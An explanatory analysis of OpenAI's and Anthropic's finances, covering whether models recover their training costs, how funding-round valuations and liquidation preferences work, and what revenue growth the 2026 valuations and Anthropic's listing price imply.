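Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Revenue and costs were not available for each model, so they counted everything OpenAI sold in those four months. By their figures, revised in March 2026, revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of around 30%. Staff cost another $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs. It probably made a loss after paying Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement.

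They then compared the gross profit with the roughly $5 billion they estimated OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before the launch. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5, the model's gross profit had covered about 40% of that spending, so *r* was about 0.4. At the same rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion.

The result depends on how much research spending is counted towards GPT-5. Including the work the model drew on from before those four months would raise its cost, while excluding the part of the $5 billion that went on later models and other products would lower it. GPT-5 would have paid for itself only if at least 60% of the $5 billion was excluded and none of the earlier work was counted. That is conceivable, but it's a lot to assume. Epoch AI does business with both OpenAI and Anthropic, though it says neither reviewed the analysis.

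Anthropic's 2026 results are more favourable. In the first nine months of the year, its revenue exceeded all its compute spending, including the training of new models, by $14.4 billion. After all other operating costs except share-based pay and non-cash donations, it had an adjusted profit of about $4.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in the whole of 2025. Nine months of revenue were therefore roughly enough to cover those costs and repay the previous year's research compute.

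This is good evidence that a lab's models can earn back their cost, and even that *r* can exceed *g* for a while, but it is less clear whether this is usual. Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold in the year, so almost any earlier investment would look cheap by comparison. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the researchers who worked on the 2025 models. Anthropic's full operating result for the nine months was a loss of $1.3 billion.

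### How long a model earns money, and at what price

A model has to earn back the cost of its training before customers leave for a better one. Sevilla and colleagues write that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

A customer who moves from one Claude model to the next still pays Anthropic, so Anthropic doesn't necessarily lose business when its models are replaced quickly. But if a lab has to release a new model every few months just to keep its customers, it can't easily pause training, which makes training closer to a running cost, like rent, than an investment. The research behind one model also helps with the next, which makes it even harder to assign costs to individual models.

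Recent experience suggests that customers respond quickly to model quality. OpenAI's run rate stopped growing around the time of GPT-6.2's poor reception. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's third quarter was slower because its models had become less useful relative to rivals', and mentions that people disliked three successive versions of Opus, one of its main models. Both cases make it hard to believe that a lab could stop training and rely on its existing products for long, though neither proves that the models caused the slowdown.

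Falling prices create a similar problem. AI companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. The price of a given level of performance falls about 50-fold a year at the median, according to Epoch AI research that Dubach cites in his article on rebar. One cause is competition from open models, which anyone can download and run. Dubach's example is Qwen 3.5-35B, an open model that matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Sonnet. Dubach argues that if an open model can match a lab's new model within six months, the lab may never earn the return in Amodei's example.

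The labs' own prices have fallen much more slowly, because they keep replacing their models with better ones. Sacra lists the later Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4.5. In the more capable Opus line, version 4.7 costs $25 per million output tokens, according to a reply to *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Version 5.5 costs $20, and Anthropic now charges $50 for Fable 5.1, which it sells for demanding, long-running projects. Price reductions cost Anthropic $600 million in the third quarter, under 4% of revenue.

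Serving costs also fall as chips and software improve, so lower prices need not mean lower margins. Margins will shrink, though, if prices fall faster than costs. Total sales must also keep rising to pay for larger training budgets. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) concludes that for the companies to become profitable, customers will have to spend more in total even as each unit of AI gets cheaper.

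### Whether training budgets level off

Amodei's example turns a profit only when training costs stop growing so fast, and there is little sign of that yet. Anthropic's spending on compute of all kinds was four times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and nearly five times as high in the third. Its revenue grew even faster over both periods, which is how the company came close to breaking even. But between the second and third quarters, compute spending rose by 78% and revenue by 47%. Some of the increase in compute spending came from the high price of short-term compute, and some from serving more customers, so it overstates any growth in training costs.

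Each lab might prefer that all of them spent less on training, but a lab that cut its training budget alone would risk falling behind. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI do more and more of the research that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Its rivals presumably reason the same way.

Sevilla and colleagues describe several ways a lab could earn money from a model for longer. One lab might gain a lasting lead through better methods or more compute. Labs might settle into different niches, or build models that learn from each customer, which would make switching harder. Any of these would raise *r*, but a lab could easily spend the extra money on an even larger successor.

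Labs also have to order much of their compute before they know what customers will buy. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was spending cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin it (Fortune, 2026). In the third quarter it had bought too little and paid extra to catch up, which reduced its profit. Buying too much would be more dangerous, because sales would not cover the bills. Anthropic could cover a small excess from its own cash flow. OpenAI already relies on investors to cover about half its costs, so it depends much more on the terms on which they will buy its shares.

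## What a funding round's valuation measures

A funding round's valuation can be stated after the new money comes in (post-money) or before it (pre-money):

> post-money valuation = price per share × all shares after the round
>
> pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − new money
>
> percentage sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a $122 billion round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The pre-money valuation was therefore $730 billion, and the new investors bought 14.3% of the company (122 ÷ 852).

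The announcement gave no share price, but it can be calculated from a contract that Amazon, one of the buyers, published. In *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter covering most of its investment, Amazon agreed to pay $34,999,999,447.98 for 50,895,254 shares, or about $687.69 each. At that price, $852 billion corresponds to about 1.24 billion shares, of which roughly 177 million were new.

A post-money valuation can rise while the share price stays the same. In February, Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to GeekWire. That made the post-money valuation $840 billion. Other investors then added $12 billion, raising it to $852 billion.

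A funding round's valuation also depends on which shares are counted, as does Anthropic's valuation at its listing. Funding rounds normally use the fully diluted number, which includes shares that employees could still acquire through options (rights to buy at a fixed price). Stock market values usually leave those out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gives 13.09 billion Anthropic shares on the narrower count and 15.93 billion with options and promised employee shares. The wider count makes the valuation 22% higher at any given share price.

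### Money promised and money paid

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", and much of it had yet to arrive. Amazon had promised $50 billion but had to pay only $15 billion at the end of March. It would owe the other $35 billion once OpenAI listed in the United States or met certain milestones, according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Amazon could pay earlier, and the promise would lapse at the end of 2028. The public version of the contract leaves out the milestones. SoftBank planned to pay its $30 billion in three equal instalments, in April, July and October, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

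Those two schedules left $55 billion, or 45% of the round, unpaid at closing. OpenAI had received at most $67 billion, about 8% of its valuation. If only that money were counted, the post-money valuation would have been $797 billion and investors would have bought 8.4% of the company.

Amazon's missing $35 billion made more difference to OpenAI's cash than to its valuation. Excluding it would have lowered the valuation by 4%, to $817 billion. But it would cover about nine months of the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

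Amazon's conditions also made the money least certain when OpenAI would most need it, because a company that is doing badly is less likely to list or reach its milestones. Amazon could also refuse to pay if OpenAI became insolvent, and the commitment would end if the two companies terminated a separate agreement to work together. But Amazon could still buy the shares at $687.69 if their value rose well above that. This right was valuable, so Amazon was getting more than just shares for the money it paid.

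Of the outstanding $55 billion, $45 billion arrived within about four months, leaving SoftBank's last $10 billion, due in October. Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion by early August, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). Amazon was free to pay early, so its payments do not prove that OpenAI had met a milestone. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion to pay its July instalment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

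OpenAI's previous round was even more conditional. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion round at a post-money valuation of $300 billion. Investors were to pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). If OpenAI failed to reorganise its ownership in time, the second payment would shrink to $10 billion, reducing the total raised to $20 billion and the post-money valuation to $280 billion. OpenAI reorganised, and SoftBank made the final payment on 26 December, almost nine months after the announcement, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

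Anthropic's announced totals need similar care. Anthropic (2026) said that its $65 billion round, announced in May, included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

### The main rounds since 2023

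The table gives the full amount announced in each round, even if investors didn't pay it all at once. OpenAI's two earlier announcements appear in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). For Anthropic, Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists the November 2024 investment, InterCapital gives the September 2025 round, and Quartz (2026) gives the February 2026 valuation. The pre-money valuations and percentages are calculated from the other columns, and dashes mark missing figures.

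| Round | Money raised | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Percentage sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $150.4 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $260 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $730 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, September 2023 (Amazon) | $4 billion | – | – | – |
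| Anthropic, November 2024 | $4 billion | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $58 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $170 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $350 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $900 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

OpenAI also took money from Microsoft in 2023, but neither company announced a valuation. OpenAI's autumn 2026 round is missing because it was still incomplete in early December.

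Anthropic's post-money valuation was $380 billion in February 2026, and its pre-money valuation in May, which excludes the new investment, was $900 billion. The company's estimated value had risen by $520 billion in about three and a half months, but Anthropic received none of that $520 billion.

The table also leaves out tender offers, in which employees or early investors sell existing shares to new buyers. As with a funding round, a tender offer can produce a valuation when the share price is multiplied by the total number of shares. But the company issues no new shares, and the money goes to the sellers. OpenAI's widely reported $500 billion valuation of October 2025 came from a tender offer, which added nothing to the company's cash.

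### One price for every share

A post-money valuation is an extrapolation from the price of the shares sold in a funding round. In May 2026 investors bought 6.7% of Anthropic, most of it at $589.01 a share, according to Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies. The $965 billion valuation is calculated as if the other 93.3%, which nobody sold in the round, were worth the same per share.

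This makes the valuation very sensitive to what a few buyers will pay. If they had offered 10% more for the same new shares, Anthropic would have raised another $6.5 billion, and its valuation would have risen by $96.5 billion.

The price of a small stake may overstate the value of the whole company. The buyers in a round are the investors who think the company is worth at least the asking price. Those who think it is overpriced stay out, since they have no easy way to bet against a private company. To sell half the company, the owners would have to win over some of those sceptics, probably by lowering the price.

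A round's valuation can also be too low. A company may accept a lower price to close the round quickly or to attract a particular investor, and existing owners may refuse to sell because they think their shares are worth more. The round doesn't show which error is larger, because nobody has tried to sell the rest of the shares.

Investors use funding-round prices to value their shares in their own accounts. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, citing price changes in Anthropic's funding rounds, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

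### Shares that get their money back first

The multiplication also assumes that all shares are equally valuable. Start-ups usually sell new investors preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. One common right is a liquidation preference, which means that if someone buys the company or it closes down, preferred shareholders get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. They can instead convert to ordinary shares if their percentage of the sale price would be worth more.

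Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of an invented company, with a guarantee of getting that money back first. The post-money valuation is $1 billion. There are two equally likely outcomes: another firm buys the company for $1 billion, or for only $100 million. In millions of dollars, ignoring debts and the time the investor has to wait:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
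| New investor, 10% of shares | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Other owners, 90% of shares | 900 | 0 | 450 |
| Whole company | 1,000 | 100 | 550 |

The investor has paid a fair price, $100 million for something worth $100 million. But the whole company is worth $550 million on average, so the $1 billion valuation is 82% too high. Each ordinary share is worth half as much as a preferred one. Without the guarantee, the investor would get only $10 million in the bad outcome, and the 10% stake would be worth $55 million.

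The preference matters less when a bad outcome is unlikely. If the company were certain to sell for at least $1 billion, the investor would never need the preference, so it would add nothing to the share price. A valuation is therefore most misleading for a risky company whose new investors have strong protection.

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, finance professors Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) measured this effect in 135 American unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. In the study's final version, from 2019, they estimated that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value. For 14 companies, the reported figure was more than twice the estimated fair value. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56% on average, and 65 of the 135 companies would have fallen below $1 billion at fair value.

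To get these estimates, Gornall and Strebulaev used the companies' legal filings to reconstruct who would be paid what in different circumstances. The average company had eight classes of shares. The researchers modelled how much each company might eventually be worth, using methods that finance researchers apply to options. They assumed that the price of the newest shares was correct, calculated the value of the whole company that was consistent with that price, and then valued each class separately.

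Their method isolates the effect of the investors' special rights. It can't show whether the investors were too optimistic about the business, because it assumes they paid the right price for their own shares. It also depends on assumptions about how uncertain the company's future is.

The payments company Square is the study's main example. In 2014 Square sold preferred shares at $15.46 each, for a post-money valuation of $6 billion. Square guaranteed the buyers at least $18.56 a share if it listed, and gave them the right to get at least their money back before other shareholders in a sale or liquidation. Under the study's model, the company's fair value was $2.2 billion.

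Square listed a year later at $9 a share. The protected investors received extra shares to make up the difference, at the expense of the other owners. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) puts Square's value just before the listing at $2.66 billion, much closer to the model's estimate than to $6 billion. This gives the model some support, but Square is only one company, and its prospects may have changed during the year.

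Generous terms can make a company's valuation rise even as its value falls. The rocket company SpaceX raised money in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, and promised the new investors twice their money back. Its post-money valuation rose by 36% from the previous round, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell by 67%.

### Terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

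OpenAI's and Anthropic's known guarantees are weaker than those of Square or SpaceX. The shares promised in OpenAI's March 2025 round carried a liquidation preference of one times the investment. If someone had bought the company for $100 billion after that round, the new investors, with 13.3% of the shares, could have taken back their $40 billion, or 40% of the price, before ordinary shareholders received anything. Forge Global lists the same preference for Anthropic's May 2026 shares.

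These preferences probably inflated the valuations only slightly. SoftBank's OpenAI shares automatically become ordinary shares if the company lists, which ends the money-back guarantee. A company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars has few potential buyers, so investors are more likely to get their money out through a listing than a takeover. In a bankruptcy, lenders would be paid first, which might leave little for any shareholder.

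Amazon's contract mentions another protection, adjustments to the rate at which its preferred shares convert into ordinary ones. Such adjustments usually give investors extra ordinary shares if the company later sells shares at a lower price. The contract does not set out the terms, so the value of this protection is unclear.

The study's 48% average comes from much smaller companies, some of which had given investors far stronger protection. About 15% had guaranteed a return at listing, 24% had let investors block a listing at a low price, and 30% had put the newest investors ahead of all others. The average should therefore not be used to adjust OpenAI's or Anthropic's valuation, either by subtracting 48% or by dividing by 1.48.

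### Whether informed buyers make the price reliable

One reply to these doubts is that many well-informed buyers took part in the recent rounds. OpenAI named more than twenty investment firms, including BlackRock, Fidelity and Temasek, and Anthropic's list was similarly long. Firms like these can study a company's accounts and negotiate terms before investing. If many of them agree to pay the same price, that is better evidence than one enthusiastic buyer paying it.

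This argument is fairly weak for OpenAI's March 2026 round. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided $110 billion of the $122 billion. *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes only the other $12 billion to a broader group of investors, who bought about 1.4% of the company at a price the three largest investors had already accepted in February. More than $3 billion of the round came from individuals investing through their banks. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing services or chips to OpenAI, so they had reasons to invest beyond the return on the shares.

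The argument is stronger for Anthropic. Four investment firms led its May round, and only $15 billion of the $65 billion came from the cloud companies' earlier commitments, although memory-chip suppliers provided some of the rest. Public investors valued the company more highly when it listed in November. Later buyers can be wrong too, but their higher valuation makes it less likely that the $965 billion reflected the enthusiasm of just a few firms.

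Even so, expert buyers only have to judge the shares they are offered, not the value of an employee's ordinary shares or the price that would attract buyers for the whole company. Professional investors also make the mistake Gornall and Strebulaev describe. Mutual funds usually record all their shares in a start-up at the latest price, whatever rights those shares carry. The fund manager John Hancock reported the same price for its ordinary and preferred shares in the betting company DraftKings, though the preferred shares were worth 35% more in the model. In a survey the study cites, 91% of venture capitalists said unicorns were overvalued.

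A long list of informed buyers is good evidence that the price was reasonable for a small stake on the terms they received, but weaker evidence of what all the shares together would sell for. In May, those buyers paid a price that valued Anthropic at $965 billion when its annualised revenue had recently passed $47 billion, so they must have expected sales to grow enormously.

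## Why investors pay many times revenue

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annual revenue. In May 2026, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and had annualised revenue of $47 billion, a multiple of about 20.5. Investors often use revenue multiples to value companies with little or no profit.

The multiple depends heavily on which revenue is used. In November, Anthropic listed at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That was 18.5 times its October run rate, 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and more than 42 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted figure, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026), and counting only the shares that existed at the time, worth about $1.1 trillion,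 lowers the multiple of annualised third-quarter revenue from 22 to 16.

The table uses annualised revenue because it is the only measure available for both companies at most of these dates. Where no figure exists for the month of the deal, the table shows the nearest figures before and after. The run rates for Anthropic's two earlier rounds come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
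| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $157 billion | $3.4 billion (mid-year) to $6 billion (year-end) | 26 to 46 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | Up to 37 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 (tender offer) | $500 billion | $13 billion (August) to $21.4 billion (year-end) | 23 to 38 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | Over $25 billion (February) | Up to 34 |
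| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | 20.5 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 (incomplete) | $1.25 trillion | About $50 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (listing) | $1.5 trillion | About $81 billion (October) | 18.5 |

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and the listing, but its revenue run rate rose about sixteenfold, so its multiple roughly halved. OpenAI's multiple was higher than Anthropic's in both spring and autumn 2026. The autumn gap was wider when annual revenue was calculated as four times third-quarter revenue, with OpenAI valued at 31 times revenue and Anthropic at 22. Subtracting its cloud partners' cut from Anthropic's revenue would raise its multiple to 25 at most.

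### How other companies compare

Subscription software companies usually sell for 5 to 15 times revenue, according to an investment memo by Galileo Research (2026). The largest technology companies fall within that range. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, puts the combined market value of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla at $23.7 trillion in his slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). The same group, with Oracle in place of Tesla, has yearly revenue of about $2.6 trillion, judging by a comparison in Dina (2026), *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*. These figures imply a multiple of roughly 9 for companies that already make enormous profits.

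Investors pay much higher multiples of revenue for some smaller companies that they expect to benefit from AI. The software company Palantir and the cloud company Nebius have traded at about 55 times revenue, according to a Financial Times comparison cited in Dina (2026), *Anthropic IPO*. One Anthropic investor told the newspaper that a company growing 800% a year should fetch at least 30 times revenue, which would value Anthropic at $3 trillion.

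Damodaran calls this pricing, which means looking at what other people pay for similar companies, rather than valuing, which means estimating the cash a business will produce. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), he recalls predicting that investors would price both AI companies on run rates and similar measures. If Palantir's shares are too expensive, an investor who uses them to price Anthropic will overprice Anthropic too.

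Companies have gone public at very different multiples of revenue. The rocket and AI company SpaceX listed in June 2026 at 94.5 times its 2025 revenue. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba listed at 19.8 times revenue in 2014 and the oil producer Saudi Aramco at 4.8 times in 2019, according to R&D World. Aramco had made $111 billion of net income the year before, far more than either of the others, but investors did not expect an oil company of that size to multiply its sales. The fairest comparison for Anthropic is its multiple of 42 times trailing revenue, which is high but well below SpaceX's.

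### The revenue a price requires

A simple formula connects today's price to future sales:

> value today = future revenue × profit margin × price-earnings ratio ÷ (1 + required return)^years

The profit margin is the share of revenue left after all costs and tax. The price-earnings ratio is what investors will then pay for each dollar of yearly profit. The required return is the yearly gain they want in exchange for the risk. The formula leaves out any cash the company builds up or pays out before then.

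Take Anthropic's $1.5 trillion, and suppose investors want 12% a year for five years. Their shares must then be worth about $2.64 trillion in 2031. At a price-earnings ratio of 25, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of $106 billion, and at a 25% margin it would need $423 billion of revenue to make that profit. In billions of dollars:

> future revenue = 1,500 × 1.12⁵ ÷ (0.25 × 25) ≈ 423

Four times third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, so sales would have to grow 6.2-fold, or 44% a year for five years.

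The ratio of 25 is typical of large technology companies. Nasdaq 100 companies traded at about 25 times their expected profits and 34 times their past profits in August, according to Fortune (2026). The 25% margin is more speculative. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, before tax and share-based pay.

Rearranging the formula shows where the multiple of 22 comes from:

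> revenue multiple = margin × price-earnings ratio × ((1 + growth) ÷ (1 + required return))^years
>
> 22 ≈ 0.25 × 25 × (1.44 ÷ 1.12)⁵

If Anthropic's sales grew by only 12% a year, the same as the required return, the last term would be 1 and the multiple would be 6.25. On these assumptions, investors at the listing paid about three and a half times what the company would be worth at that growth rate.

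The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in five years | Growth needed each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $423 billion | 44% |
| Margin of 15% | $705 billion | 60% |
| Margin of 35% | $302 billion | 35% |
| Price-earnings ratio of 15 | $705 billion | 60% |
| Required return of 15% | $483 billion | 48% |
| 20% more shares | $508 billion | 50% |

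Allowing more time lowers the required growth rate but raises the final target, because investors would want returns for the extra years. Over ten years, Anthropic would need to grow by 27% a year and reach $745 billion.

The last row shows the effect of dilution. If Anthropic issues 20% more shares, today's buyers will own a smaller part of the company, so the whole company must be worth 20% more for their shares to reach the same value. The row assumes the company gets no cash for the new shares, as when it gives them to staff. Selling shares also dilutes owners, but it brings in money the company can use to grow. In Anthropic's listing, investors bought 1.127 billion shares, most of them new, according to Anthropic (2026), and Oreskovic reports that partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Together, these purchases make up about 8% of the shares counted in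 the $1.5 trillion valuation.

OpenAI is likely to need more outside money, so dilution matters more to its investors. Under the original assumptions, a price of $1.25 trillion requires $352 billion of revenue in five years, or growth of 48% a year from $50 billion. At that valuation, OpenAI would have to issue 3.6% more shares to cover a year's cash burn of $45 billion. Five such years would increase the number of shares by 19% and raise the required growth to 53% a year. The higher the share price, the fewer shares OpenAI would have to issue.

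### What analysts thought the price required

In June 2026, PitchBook did a similar calculation for Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. It also used a required return of 12% and concluded that the company would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (cash left after running costs and capital spending) in 2030. PitchBook expected 30% to 35% of revenue to become free cash flow, so Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue that year. Revenue would have to grow by 62% to 73% a year from a base of $50 billion. PitchBook described that as slower than Anthropic's recent growth but faster than any software company had sustained at such a size.

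PitchBook's test is considerably harder to meet than the formula above, which requires only $272 billion of revenue by 2031 to justify the same $965 billion valuation. Most of the difference comes from how each method values the company at the end of the forecast. PitchBook assumed that cash flow would grow by only 3% a year after 2030, which makes each dollar of cash flow worth about $11 (1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03)), compared with $25 for each dollar of profit in the formula. It acknowledged that this growth rate is conservative for a company still growing fast in 2030. Scaled up to a $1.5 trillion valuation, its estimate of the revenue required in 2030 becomes roughly $535 billion to $700 billion.

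PitchBook also valued Anthropic in three scenarios. With a gross margin below 35%, the company was worth $180 billion to $290 billion. In the middle case it was worth $550 billion to $875 billion, still below the price investors had just paid. With a gross margin of at least 55% and $400 billion to $500 billion of revenue in 2030, it was worth $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. The November listing price falls within this range.

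Some evidence since June supports the optimistic case. PitchBook had said it would take a more favourable view if the run rate was above $65 billion at the listing, and Anthropic's was $81 billion. But PitchBook had also called the third quarter the real test of whether compute costs would keep falling as a share of sales. That share rose, partly because Anthropic bought so much compute at short notice.

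New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, was much more pessimistic. Dina reports that it called Anthropic "the most ridiculous IPO of 2026" when investors expected a $2 trillion valuation. The firm calculated that to justify that price, Anthropic would need revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035, about 1.4 times the combined sales of seven of the largest technology companies. That figure is so high largely because it assumes an after-tax margin of only 10% for a decade. The firm calculated that Anthropic would need a profit of $358 billion in 2035. At a 25% margin, Anthropic could make that profit on sales of about $1.4 trillion, which is still a huge amount.

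Damodaran's late-October valuation of $1.48 trillion was close to the eventual listing price. It assumed revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of just over 27%, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). His estimates of 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance professor Ludovic Phalippou (2026) rejects such exercises altogether because of this uncertainty. Phalippou argues that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years, and that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. Small changes to long-term assumptions can raise an analyst's valuation from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

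The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know what Anthropic is worth, but weaker against working backwards from the price, because that does not require a forecast. If Anthropic's sales grow by 20% in 2027, they will have to grow much faster than 44% a year in the remaining years to justify a price of $1.5 trillion.

Cape Fear Advisors shows how much an investor's return on Anthropic could depend on the coming year's revenue. Suppose someone buys the company at $2 trillion, and after the coming year its revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade, starting from $60 billion. If Anthropic's revenue in the coming year is $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5% available from US government bonds. If it is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

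### The case for a high multiple

Anthropic has already beaten forecasts that once looked ambitious. The investment firm Coatue, which helped lead its February 2026 round, had projected 2026 revenue of $18 billion and a loss of $14 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, according to AllMind. In the first nine months of the year alone, Anthropic had sales of $33.2 billion and an adjusted operating profit.

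The required growth of 44% a year is also much slower than recent growth. It works out to less than 10% a quarter, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, which investors regarded as a slowdown. Growth could slow much further and still justify the listing price, provided margins reached 25%. Damodaran also notes that 1,900 businesses now spend more than $1 million a year on Claude, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier.

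Sceptics reply that growth from a small base is a poor guide to growth from a large one. Adding 44% to $67.8 billion takes about $30 billion of new sales. Growing at the same rate in the fifth year would take about $129 billion, nearly twice Anthropic's present annual revenue. The optimistic case also depends on investors continuing to pay high multiples of earnings. Coatue's longer projection valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in 2030, on expected revenue of only $200 billion the following year, by assuming that investors would still pay 41 times earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. At 25 times, the same forecast gives a valuation of $1.2 trillion.

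Another argument for a high multiple is that customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. Damodaran lists limited compute among the reasons its growth slowed in the third quarter. If that was the main reason, sales should pick up as new data centres open, and the slowdown is little evidence of weak demand. But Damodaran also lists OpenAI's gains in market share and businesses' moves to cheaper open models, and more compute alone would not bring those customers back. The 14% rise in Anthropic's run rate in October is consistent with the supply explanation, though one month is weak evidence.

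The most optimistic investors expect AI companies to sell into a far larger market than software. Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) puts the global software market at about $1 trillion and argues that AI companies can also compete for work that firms now pay lawyers and analysts to do. Galileo Research estimates that the world spends about $44 trillion a year on labour. Anthropic's $423 billion would be less than 1% of that.

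The argument that a company needs only a small share of a vast market is appealing, but it can justify almost any price. In his slides, Damodaran dismisses a banking estimate of a $22 trillion market for SpaceX's AI business as closer to hallucination. An AI company also can't expect to collect the full wage of every worker whose tasks its model performs, because customers will want to save money by switching. If several labs can do the same work, competition may push the price down towards the cost of the compute.

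But investors don't need to think this larger market is likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Anthropic is worth $6 trillion in today's money and an 80% chance that it is worth $375 billion. The average is $1.5 trillion, so that price is fair even though the company will most likely be worth a quarter of it. A venture capital fund can take such bets because it has many investments, but someone with most of their savings in one company probably can't.

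### The big market delusion

This reasoning can go wrong when investors apply it to many companies at once, a problem Damodaran calls the big market delusion. The prospect of a huge market attracts many companies, and the founders and investors behind each believe theirs will take a large share. Each plan may be plausible by itself, but the market is not big enough for all of them to succeed.

Suppose five labs compete for a market in which only one can survive, and the survivor will be worth $5 trillion in today's money. If investors value each lab at $1.5 trillion, they are giving each a 30% chance of winning. Those chances add up to 150%. Together, investors have valued the five labs at $7.5 trillion, but the labs will be worth only $5 trillion, even if one of them was a bargain.

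Damodaran's slides apply this test to the industry. He assumes that companies selling AI products and services are together worth $5 trillion, probably an underestimate, and that their operating margin will average 20%. They would then need $5 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years, or more than $8 trillion if the market takes fifteen years to mature. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, puts their present revenue at about $250 billion, counting run rates leaked by the largest companies. To reach $5 trillion in ten years, sales would have to grow twentyfold, or by about 35% a year.

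OpenAI and Anthropic compete for some of the revenue they need to pass this test. To justify their prices of $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion, they would together need about $775 billion of yearly revenue in five years, nearly six times their latest combined run rate. If OpenAI wins customers from Anthropic, as Damodaran thinks it did in the third quarter, it gets closer to its own target without bringing the two companies closer to their combined target.

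The usual reply is that a large market can support several winners, as cloud computing did with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. AI spending could also grow enough for every leading lab to reach its target. The two views are compatible, since Damodaran estimated that Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.48 trillion while doubting the sums implied for the industry. The delusion argument is about the industry total and does not show which company is too expensive.

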